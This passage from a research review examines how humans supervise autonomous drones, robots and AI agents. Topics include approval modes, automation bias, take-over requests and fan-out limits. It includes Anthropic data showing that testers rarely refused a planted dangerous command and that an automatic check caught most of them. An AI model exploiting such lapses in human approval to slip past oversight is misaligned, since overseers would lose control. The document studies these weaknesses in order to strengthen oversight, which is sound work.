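| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
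| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto were both significantly better than manual and advice on accuracy, workload and distress, and did not differ significantly from each other. Consent did better than advice even though the drones gave the same information in both. With advice, participants read the drone's opinion and then picked the label from a menu, while with consent the label was already in place. Some participants said that advice still left them with the whole task of classifying. Much of the benefit of consent may have come from the time it saved.

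The gain in accuracy was small. Each mission had 26 targets. The drones missed two and mislabelled two. If the percentages are out of all 26, a participant in veto mode who did nothing would have scored 84.6%. The actual average was 88.5%, so supervision added about one correct target per mission.

The drones' mistakes give a clearer reason to prefer consent to veto. In veto mode, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest soldiers that the drones had overlooked. Rebensky and colleagues conclude that people had become complacent, and recommend that a human confirm each identification. They also say that participants were best at correcting labels and choosing routes with consent, but their results don't quite support this. Participants left more wrong labels uncorrected with each step up in autonomy, so they did better with advice than with consent. Nobody chose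 a wrong route with advice either, though the route counts are too small to rank the modes.

Trust did not differ significantly between the four levels on a ten-point questionnaire. The researchers also counted the photographs that participants took themselves, as a sign of distrust in the drones. People took the most with advice, but the combined test of both measures narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The researchers dropped six people for extreme values on these measures, which may have hidden some of the variation. Photographs are also an ambiguous sign of distrust, because participants were supposed to take one whenever they saw a soldier a drone had missed. The questionnaire at least suggests that people in veto mode checked less without trusting the drones more.

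The drones kept flying while their requests waited in a list marked "urgent", so they lost no flight time when supervisors answered slowly. This gave consent an advantage that it would not always have. In Barr and colleagues' earthquake search, an unanswered request about a high-confidence find halts part of the search.

### Accepting, rejecting or ignoring advice

In Rebensky's consent mode, a participant had to deal with a request to clear it from the list. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less...*, let participants ignore the agent's suggestions. They recruited 32 people through Facebook and analysed data from the 31 who finished. Participants guided aircraft past a danger zone to a landing strip in 40-second missions. An agent suggested routes, and the participant could click a green tick or arrow to accept, click a red cross to reject,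 steer the aircraft by hand, or do nothing. The agent's false-positive and false-negative rates were both 10%.

Each agent's picture showed a human-like or machine-like figure wearing one, two or three stars. Participants had two stars, so the agent was nominally their subordinate, equal or superior. Everyone completed 24 missions, four with each of the six agents.

Gall and Stanton counted accepting an agent's recommendation as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or switching to manual control as no trust. By this measure, participants trusted the agent in 1,688 of 8,195 cases, or 21%. The odds of acceptance (acceptances divided by all other responses) were 56% higher for one-star agents than for three-star ones, 32% lower for machine-like agents than for human-like ones, and 57% lower in hard missions than in easy ones.

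The finding about rank is doubtful because participants hardly seem to have noticed the agent's rank. After each mission they rated the agent from 1 (follower) to 7 (leader), and all six agents averaged between 3.75 and 3.95. The finding about appearance also needs repeating, since in an earlier experiment with the same simulator, a human-like agent had no significant effect on trust.

A larger problem is that supervisors may ignore advice without distrusting it. The 8,195 cases come from 744 missions, which is 11 per mission, or one every three and a half seconds. A person with up to eight aircraft on the screen may not have had time to read each suggestion, which would explain the low acceptance in hard missions without any loss of trust. The measure also counts rejecting a wrong suggestion as distrust, although a good supervisor should reject it.

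Manual control may distort the counts further. The software recorded 3,231 cases with three-star agents and 2,235 with one-star agents, although participants flew the same number of missions with each. If the extra cases were mostly clicks on aircraft, the software would have counted distrust each time a participant steered the same plane. To separate trust from lack of time, an experimenter would need to know whether the participant had looked at the suggestion and whether the suggestion was right.

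### Proposals that come with reasons

A supervisor can judge a proposal better if the machine shows the basis for it, a design principle researchers call transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency, six of which asked people to respond to proposals. For example, participants chose between plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, or decided whether to accept an air traffic system's advice on avoiding conflicts between aircraft. Usually, the lowest level of transparency showed only the plan, the next added the machine's reasons, and the highest added the expected outcome and how uncertain it was.

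Three of the six experiments found that people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones when they had more information. One found no difference in accuracy, and none found that it got worse. This is better evidence that the information helped than a rise in approvals would be, because an explanation that merely made the machine more persuasive would also have led people to accept more wrong proposals.

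More information had an inconsistent effect on response speed. People responded more slowly in one experiment, faster in two, and showed no difference in another. Extra information takes time to read, but it can save the supervisor from looking for it elsewhere. None of the six experiments found a change in workload, whether measured by questionnaires, eye-tracking or performance on a second task.

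It is unclear how much stated uncertainty contributes. Each level included everything from the level below, and uncertainty typically appeared together with the predicted outcome, so a gain at the highest level could come from either. An experiment would have to add only the uncertainty to find out. Rebensky and colleagues propose a similar way to show uncertainty for drones, with a confidence rating beside each label so that supervisors know which labels to check.

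Giving reasons can also make people check less. In one of the experiments, airline pilots who reviewed software's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other airports verified the plans less often when the software was more transparent. That saves time if the explanation already contains what they would have looked up, but it is dangerous if the explanation is wrong. *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates* (Bhattacharyya and Carroll, 2022) describes a computer model of trust by Lebiere and colleagues that points to the same danger. The model draws on data from a simulated search and rescue task, where cues such as the number of sensors collecting data changed how much people relied on the automation. Lebiere and colleagues predict that such cues could lead people to rely on it too much or too little.

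The review's conclusions apply mainly to novices, as 12 of the 17 experiments tested students or other people without relevant expertise. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because the experiments reported them too differently.

Melih, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence*, report a much larger benefit from explanations and shared control, but their numbers are not usable as evidence. In their simulated chemical spill, five AI agents produced a complete plan that an incident commander could only accept or reject, and a rejection made the agents start again. The reported workload was 81 out of 100, against 25 for their own system, which explained its proposals and let people change parts of them. They write that they recruited six experts, but they describe no ethical approval or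 consent procedure, give no significance tests, and still label one figure a "placeholder". It is therefore unclear whether real people took part. Even if the numbers are real, the comparison could not isolate the effect of an accept-or-reject choice, because three experts shared the work in their own system, while a single commander judged the plan in the other.

### Following wrong advice about lethal force

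Most proposals in the experiments so far were right. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do when a machine's advice is worthless. In the first experiment, students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot that was in the room or projected on a screen. In the second, US adults worked online with one of three virtual robots, which differed in how human they looked and behaved.

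Each participant completed 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. In each round, eight aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had shown. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The software made the robot agree in half the rounds and disagree in the other half, regardless of the right answer. Participants did not know this, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of drone strike damage to make them take the task seriously.

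| | Students | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Departed from first answer in the missile decision after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In rounds where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among the students and 24 among the online participants. Participants were usually right the first time, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong. Averaged over all rounds, the loss was about half as large.

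Whether this deserves the name "overtrust" depends on what participants could have known. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and the robot with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

When the robot disagrees with a student with *p* = 0.72, the chance that the student's first answer is right is 72% if the robot is guessing (*q* = 0.5), so the student should keep it. If the robot is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 22%, and the student should switch. Switching makes sense whenever *q* is greater than *p*. Participants in the online experiment thought the robot was better at the task, rating its ability 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85.

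They had little chance to discover that they were wrong about this, because nobody told them whether their answers were correct. How often the robot agreed with them was a weak clue. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical student in about eight of the 12 rounds, and this one agreed in six. The experiments therefore show that people assume a machine is competent when they have no evidence either way, but not that they would keep following it after seeing it fail.

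Participants were selective about when they deferred to the robot. Students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started out more confident (66 out of 100) than those who changed it (49). In both experiments, people were more likely to keep a correct answer than an incorrect one, and less likely to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". The robot's physical presence had no detectable effect, and its form made little difference. Online participants changed their answers after 68% of disagreements with the humanoid and 65% of those with the least human-like machine.

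Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military identification, that it was not very stressful, and that people with military or emergency experience might respond differently. The robot also restated its opinion just before the missile decision, which added pressure. Every adviser was a machine, so the results cannot show whether people would have deferred as easily to a human.

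### Does it matter whether the adviser is a machine?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did compare machine and human advisers. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation.

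Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it isn't directly comparable with the much higher rates in Holbrook's experiments. If the advice was wrong half the time, it would have contradicted the participant in about half the rounds. The rate after a disagreement would then be around 46%, assuming few people switched after agreement.

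When advisers were fully trained, people switched most often on the human analyst's advice, but when advisers were still in training, they switched more often on the AI's. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an inexperienced person.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into an index, and estimated that the rate of switching after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to 25% in the middle, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overreliance among those who know a little, and appropriate reliance among those who know a lot.

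The switching rates alone do not establish this, because changing a wrong answer on good advice is not bias, and the group said to rely on AI appropriately switched less often than the group said to be averse to it. A separate analysis of accuracy gives the interpretation more support. Among people who had done badly in practice, the accuracy of their use of AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their knowledge of AI increased. But few people were near the top of the index, so the estimates there are less certain.

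Participants also had good reason to accept help. In five practice rounds with two possible answers, they got an average of 2.65 right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who got none right in practice later switched their answers after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. A trained observer would have more reason to reject a wrong recommendation, but might also reject a right one.

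### Refusing good advice

Researchers and governments pay more attention to overreliance than to underreliance. Kahn and colleagues think this is partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Their example of harmful underreliance is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Horowitz and Kahn describe overreliance in two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that together killed three people. Automated identification went wrong, and crews were in the habit of relying on the automatic settings.

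Military training may reduce both errors. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm more closely matched the quality of its advice. The researchers credit the academy's training in warfighting and AI, but accept that they cannot prove it.

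Two other explanations are possible. The cadets took the survey in May 2025, at least two years after the public did, and many people became more familiar with AI in the meantime. The course director invited 529 cadets, and the 45% who volunteered may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. The cadets are future officers, but the experiment only measured how they labelled pictures in a survey and did not test how they would act under fire.

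People may resist a machine's advice more when the question is moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants advised by the robot often questioned whether it understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some thought the robot was useful for information but not for advice, and those who followed its recommendation gave their own reasons for doing so.

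These comments may be compatible with Holbrook's results. His robot made a factual claim about what a photograph had shown, and people deferred to it. A supervisor could distrust a machine's judgement about whether to strike but still accept its claim that the people in the picture are enemies, and in practice that claim may determine whether the supervisor approves the strike. Written comments are also weak evidence of behaviour, since few people would admit to following a computer blindly.

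### Approval requests from AI agents

The newest data come from programmers who supervise AI agents. The AI company Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software on the user's computer, originally worked in consent mode, asking for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

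According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. It also isn't comparable with the 21% acceptance in Gall and Stanton's game, where a participant could ignore the agent and steer the aircraft with a click. A Claude Code user who does not approve a request holds up the work.

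A better test is to plant an error, as Anthropic did in a study of 1,053 professional testers. It hired them through a research company, and they knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

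This fits an older finding by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. After dozens of harmless requests, a user has little reason to expect a dangerous one. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, though. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

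Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943. But Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a system that blocked every command would score 100% on this test. The testers also had less at stake than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects.

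Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, though its experiment gives little reason to expect them to do this well when such requests arrive among many others.

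Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single commands, turning down 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans arrive less often than requests to run a command and cover more of the work, so they may get more attention. But people also reject safe plans because they want something different. Researchers could plant harmful steps in plans, as Anthropic did with single commands, to test whether people who reject more plans also notice more of the harmful steps.

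## What happens when a unit hands over an urgent decision?

A unit makes a *take-over request* when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. The supervisor then has only seconds to choose what the unit should do, whereas with a routine proposal, the supervisor judges an action the machine has already chosen. The supervisor must notice the request, understand what is wrong, compare the possible responses and carry one out. Someone busy with another drone may lose most of the available time before noticing the request.

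Researchers have studied this problem for longer in cars. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a driving-simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, the car issued its request seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. The drivers were doing a memory task when the request came, so those seven seconds had to cover all four steps.

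### Spoken and visual requests from a drone

*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) tested how a drone should describe a problem when it asks a person to take over. The study recruited 400 native English speakers online, with no drone experience required. Each participant watched ten videos in which a simulated drone flew by itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then ran into difficulty. A beep started a ten-second take-over request. The video then stopped, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of four flight directions or two ways of landing, the same six actions as in Faas and colleagues' experiment on restricted choice.

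The right option was often not obvious from the camera image. In one video, the drone was high up in strong wind with a mountain in view. A participant who noticed only the mountain might send the drone higher, where the wind was stronger, although the correct response was to go down.

Each participant received one of five kinds of request. One group heard only beeps. A second group heard beeps and saw the icons for the relevant sensor readings, such as wind speed and altitude, light up. The other three groups had lit icons and a spoken explanation. One of these heard full sentences, and another heard fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" The last group heard full sentences, and each icon lit up only when the voice mentioned it.

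The researchers first compared the simplest full-sentence version with the two versions without speech. They then dropped seven of the 20 scenarios from the analysis because people had understood the problem but chosen the wrong response, or had misunderstood the landing options. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming about the same number of answers for each scenario.

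| Correct choices | Beeps only | Lit icons | Lit icons and spoken sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 scenarios | 48.7% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| The 13 scenarios kept | 48.7% | 56.9% | 67.6% |
| The 7 scenarios dropped | about 49% | about 41% | about 38% |

Speech therefore improved accuracy over beeps by 19 percentage points in the 13 scenarios and by 9 points across all 20. Gundappa and colleagues tested significance only in the 13, where the spoken version was significantly better than both of the others. Those 13 are the right set for checking whether operators understand a message, but the full set is better for predicting how often the drone survives, because a crash counts even when the operator understood the problem.

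In the dropped scenarios, more information seems to have made the choices worse. In five of them, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle ahead. Many participants who learned of the damage chose to land immediately, although another icon showed that landing there was impossible. That icon was not part of the warning, so it did not light up and the voice did not mention it.

The size of these effects would probably differ in other settings. The researchers made scenarios harder after people in a pilot study found them too easy, and they interpret only whether an effect exists. The participants had nothing else to do and were already watching the drone, so the experiment tested understanding and comparing options but hardly tested noticing. They also needed no flying skill, because they acted with a single click.

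### What the request should contain

The spoken sentence gave the same sensor information as the lit icons, so its benefit came from the wording, from hearing the information as well as seeing it, or both. A group that heard speech without icons would have helped to separate these explanations, but there was none. People who heard the sentence were more confident than the beeps-only group that they had recognised the critical situation, but they did not find the solution significantly more obvious. Several said afterwards that they would have liked a hint about what to do.

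People who heard fragments instead of full sentences answered no faster, even though a typical fragment lasted 2.1 seconds and the matching sentence 3.2. They were also slightly less accurate, but that difference could be due to chance. Lighting each icon only when the voice mentioned it did not help either. Gundappa and colleagues suggest that people may want to see information as soon as it is available, in an order they choose.

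An experiment with a household robot shows in more detail which information is useful. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed non-experts a simulated robot that had failed while moving an object from a table to a kitchen counter. Participants had to identify the cause and suggest a solution. Some received no explanation, and others received one of four kinds. The simplest included only the failure (the robot could not find the object). The most effective added the last successful action (the robot had finished scanning from its current location) and the cause (the object was hidden from view). A person who knows this can suggest moving the robot or whatever is blocking its view.

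These results suggest that an urgent request should be a short, complete sentence that names the cause, with the relevant readings highlighted. It should also mention anything that rules out an obvious response, such as "landing is not possible here". Gundappa and colleagues suggest that the drone could list the available options with their advantages and problems. This would give participants the hints they wanted, but people may follow a wrong hint as readily as they approve other wrong proposals, and the experiment did not test wrong hints.

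### How many seconds are enough?

Participants took about three seconds to choose, whichever request they had received. In the three main conditions, they ran out of time before answering in only 3% of trials. Gundappa and colleagues conclude that five seconds might be enough instead of seven.

The three seconds don't include the ten-second request, during which participants could already form an opinion before the buttons appeared. In all, they had up to 17 seconds. The researchers separated the request from the response period because, in an earlier driving study by Walch and colleagues, people were slower to take the wheel when an explanation played at the same time as the request. They also cite Gold and colleagues, who found that drivers given five seconds to take over reacted faster than those given seven, but drove worse.

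Warning the supervisor early is safer than having them decide faster, if the unit can detect the problem in time. In another driving study that Gundappa and colleagues review, people responded faster when a sound alerted them 20 seconds before the request.

### Deciding now or asking for more information

A supervisor who doesn't understand a request can look for more information, but this uses up some of the time left to act. Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, gave people that choice in a web survey. The 61 respondents were stakeholders in disaster management, volunteers in rescue or relief work, or disaster victims. They classified social-media posts, satellite images and drone photographs from real disasters, deciding for example whether a building was destroyed, but did not supervise any robots. At each step they could answer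 or request more data, up to five times.

| | Stakeholders | Volunteers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 12 | 30 | 19 |
| Scenarios completed | 80 | 142 | 199 |
| Requests for more data | 11.6% | 11.7% | 9.7% |
| Correct decisions | 65.2% | 61.3% | 65.8% |
| Incorrect decisions | 32.6% | 34.8% | 30.5% |

(The last three rows add up to more than 100%, so the percentages cannot all have the same base.)

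People in every role usually decided without requesting more information, although about a third of their decisions were wrong. Dcruz and colleagues interpret the higher request rates of stakeholders and volunteers as greater attention to detail, but victims asked least and were correct slightly more often than anyone else. The researchers report no significance tests for these differences. One victim also completed 51 scenarios without a single request, which may have lowered that group's rate.

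The survey also cannot show whether extra information improves a decision. Dcruz and colleagues gave the same test to a software agent, and when the agent asked for more data, another random question replaced the current one. If the website worked the same way, respondents who asked for more data got a different question instead of more evidence about the first.

Some "incorrect" answers may have been reasonable too, because Dcruz and colleagues simplified the categories by counting minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone photographs. They recruited respondents through Facebook, LinkedIn and personal contacts. Of the 61 respondents, 52 were Indian and only 12 were stakeholders, whom they found hard to recruit. They mention no time limit, so the results provide little evidence of what professionals would do with only seconds to decide.

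### When asking for more data pays

In the survey's scoring, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 5, and each request for data deducted 1. A correct answer therefore scored 6 points more than a wrong one, so a request raised the expected score only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than about 17 percentage points.

The same reasoning works for an urgent decision if the cost of a request depends on how long it takes. Let *p*₀ be the chance of choosing correctly now and *p*₁ the chance after getting more information. Let *L* be the extra loss from a wrong choice, *c* the cost of each second of delay, and *t* the number of seconds needed. Asking pays if

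(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *c* × *t*.

Suppose a drone is in rising wind, and its supervisor must either land it on a nearby roof or fly it home. The numbers in this example are invented. A wrong choice scores 100 points less than a right one. The supervisor would choose correctly 60% of the time if they decided immediately, or 75% of the time if they first studied the camera view for four seconds.

| | Expected gain in accuracy | Expected loss from delay | Better choice |
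|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs 2 points a second | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Look first |
| Delay costs 5 points a second | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | 5 × 4 = 20 | Decide now |
| A second look, from 75% to 80%, at 2 points a second | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Decide now |

The first look breaks even at 3.75 points a second. More data is also worthless if it would not change the decision.

When a decision has a fixed deadline, the loss from delay jumps once the deadline passes. If a supervisor has seven seconds and spends four of them looking, three remain, which is the average time Gundappa's participants took to choose. A slower-than-average person would miss the deadline, and the outcome would then depend on what the drone does without an answer.

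The unit can make a similar calculation before it interrupts anyone. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) describes an earlier system in which a robot decided whether to request help based on how valuable it expected the resulting information to be. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software on data from 134 simulated missions to judge when a request would be useful. The software mostly requested help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to improve the situation.

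Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked the objects it had detected. In one ten-minute session, the learned software issued the alerts. In another, a simple rule issued them whenever the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| | Simple rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | 17.0 | 10.7 |
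| Alerts followed by human help and progress | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Time from alert to recovery | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |

The difference in recovery time could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. Participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful, so ratings alone would not have shown the improvement. Even with the learned software, more than a third of the alerts did not lead to successful help.

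### If no answer comes

A unit that gets no answer from its supervisor can wait, take a safe default action such as landing, or choose an action itself. The evidence for these options comes from different machines and tasks and does not compare the options directly.

**Waiting** is reasonable when the unit can stay where it is without causing much disruption, but a robotaxi in traffic often cannot. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treated dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked a remote human for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests delayed the replies, which added to the congestion. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo said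 at a later hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars generally stop and ask for help when unsure. He called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of cars could freeze in the same way during an earthquake, flood or fire, when rescuers most need clear roads.

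Waiting can still be better than acting on a wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus picking up children. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus, and nobody was hurt. If a wrong "go" is much more dangerous than a delay, the unit could require a second confirmation before it moves.

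Published requirements usually call for **a safe default**. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) states that after a failed handover, a robot must remain in a safe state and alert the operator. If the operator can no longer command it, it should stop or steer clear of danger. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires it to end the engagement or get more input from the operator. An earlier version of the directive also prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets by themselves when communications were lost.

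These rules do not show how well the defaults work. For weapons, the default makes sense because holding fire is usually easier to correct than hitting the wrong target. For a drone, no single action is always safe. Even landing immediately would have failed in the five scenarios where Gundappa's participants chose it by mistake.

**Acting alone** has the least direct support. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", but its announcement reports no results. In *REX* (2024), a study of household robots in which little was at stake, people preferred a robot that tried another solution and explained it over one that did nothing. This preference doesn't show that acting is safer.

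Jiang and colleagues roughly estimated what a unit loses without help by replaying 40 moments from their simulation, once with a human intervention and once with the robot continuing alone. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with the intervention. But the simulated humans answered immediately, so a real supervisor's delay would reduce the advantage.

The best default therefore depends on the unit's chance of being right and on how much is lost by stopping. Suppose the drone in the wind would choose correctly 70% of the time by itself. Acting alone would then lose 30 points on average. An emergency landing that always loses 20 points would be the better default, but one that loses 40, perhaps because it ends the search for a survivor, would be worse.

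## How many units and requests can one supervisor handle?

How many units one supervisor can handle depends mainly on how often each unit needs attention and how long the supervisor spends on it each time. Published figures range from three drones to about 100 robots, and the people who supervised the most machines had much less to do for each one.

### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of units that one person can supervise effectively *fan-out*. They usually estimate it from two quantities, which *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) defines for robots. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long, on average, a unit can work unattended before its expected performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the supervisor takes to understand the unit's situation, decide what it should do and enter the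 command.

Suppose a supervisor has just finished with one unit. It can now do without them for NT seconds, long enough for them to deal with NT / IT other units, one after another. Counting the first unit as well gives

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If a unit sends a request every four minutes and each answer takes 25 seconds, the unit works unattended for the other 215 seconds. Fan-out is then 215 / 25 + 1 = 9.6, or nine whole units.

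Careless supervision raises fan-out. A supervisor who approved every request after two seconds, without reading it, would have a fan-out of 120. Crandall and Cummings note that shorter interactions aren't always better. Interaction time is also hard to measure, because an experimenter can't see when a person starts thinking about a particular robot.

### Waiting and lost awareness

The formula describes an ideal supervisor who notices every problem at once and never has two at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that units spend waiting (WT):

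fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Units spend some of this waiting time in a queue, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. The rest comes from lost situational awareness, when the supervisor doesn't realise that a unit needs help. This delay can last from seconds to minutes, and either boredom or overload can cause it.

Cummings and Mitchell estimated these delays with a simulation in which one person supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. Including the delays lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because of lost awareness. A cut of that size would reduce a fan-out of nine to three. In a highly automated version, where the system acted unless the supervisor vetoed it and queues should hardly form, lost awareness alone still lowered capacity by 36%. Even the lower figures are upper limits, since the formula is not meant to predict the exact number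 of vehicles a person can control.

### A queue of requests

A simple queue shows how quickly waiting builds up. Suppose eight units each send a request every 240 seconds on average, and each answer takes 25 seconds. The supervisor is busy for a share of the time equal to

*ρ* = 8 × 25 / 240 = 0.83.

In the simplest random queue, the average wait before the supervisor turns to a request is

*ρ* × 25 / (1 − *ρ*) = 125 seconds.

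The supervisor is free for 17% of the time, but requests arrive irregularly, and several may come together after a quiet spell. The wait rises steeply as the free time disappears:

| Units | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 18 s |
| 6 | 63% | 42 s |
| 8 | 83% | 125 s |
| 9 | 94% | 375 s |
| 12 | 125% | Grows without limit |

Nine units are within the fan-out of 9.6, yet each request waits more than six minutes. With twelve units, three requests arrive each minute and the supervisor can answer only 2.4, so after 20 minutes about 12 requests are waiting.

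Waiting time depends on the number of units, so the fan-out formula has to be solved for a number that matches the wait it causes. In this example the number is about five, since five units produce an average wait of 27 seconds and 215 / (25 + 27) + 1 is 5.1. Lost awareness would lower the number further. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, a level this supervisor would pass with the seventh unit.

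These results assume that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that answer times vary randomly around 25 seconds, and that the supervisor takes requests in order without getting tired or losing time between them. If every answer took exactly 25 seconds, the average wait with eight units would halve to about 63 seconds. If one event affected many units at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars, the wait would be much longer.

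The most important assumption is that a unit keeps working and sending requests while earlier ones wait. An endless backlog is a danger mainly with units like this. If each unit instead stops until it gets an answer, then works for 240 seconds before its next request, the queue can't keep growing. Eight units would wait about 29 seconds on average. Twelve would wait about 70 seconds and keep the supervisor busy 90% of the time, but each would be idle for 28% of the time.

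### Fifteen aircraft or three

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested how many aircraft experienced military drone operators could handle in a simulated control room. In the first study, five operators only monitored the aircraft's health, such as engine and communication readings. The researchers improved the display between rounds.

| Display | Aircraft | Result |
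|---|---|---|
| Numbers to compare with a paper checklist | 5 | 5 minutes to check one aircraft, 13 to find the cause of a fault |
| Each reading marked normal, warning or fault | 5, then 10 | 2 minutes to check one aircraft, about 5 seconds to notice most faults |
| Readings combined into four groups | 10 to 20 | Operators felt they were losing control at the 17th aircraft |
| One icon per aircraft and an alert for leaving the route | 10 to 20 | Operators managed 15 to 17 |
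| Graphs of each reading over time added | 10 to 20 | Operators managed up to 10, but usually found the cause of a fault within 5 minutes |

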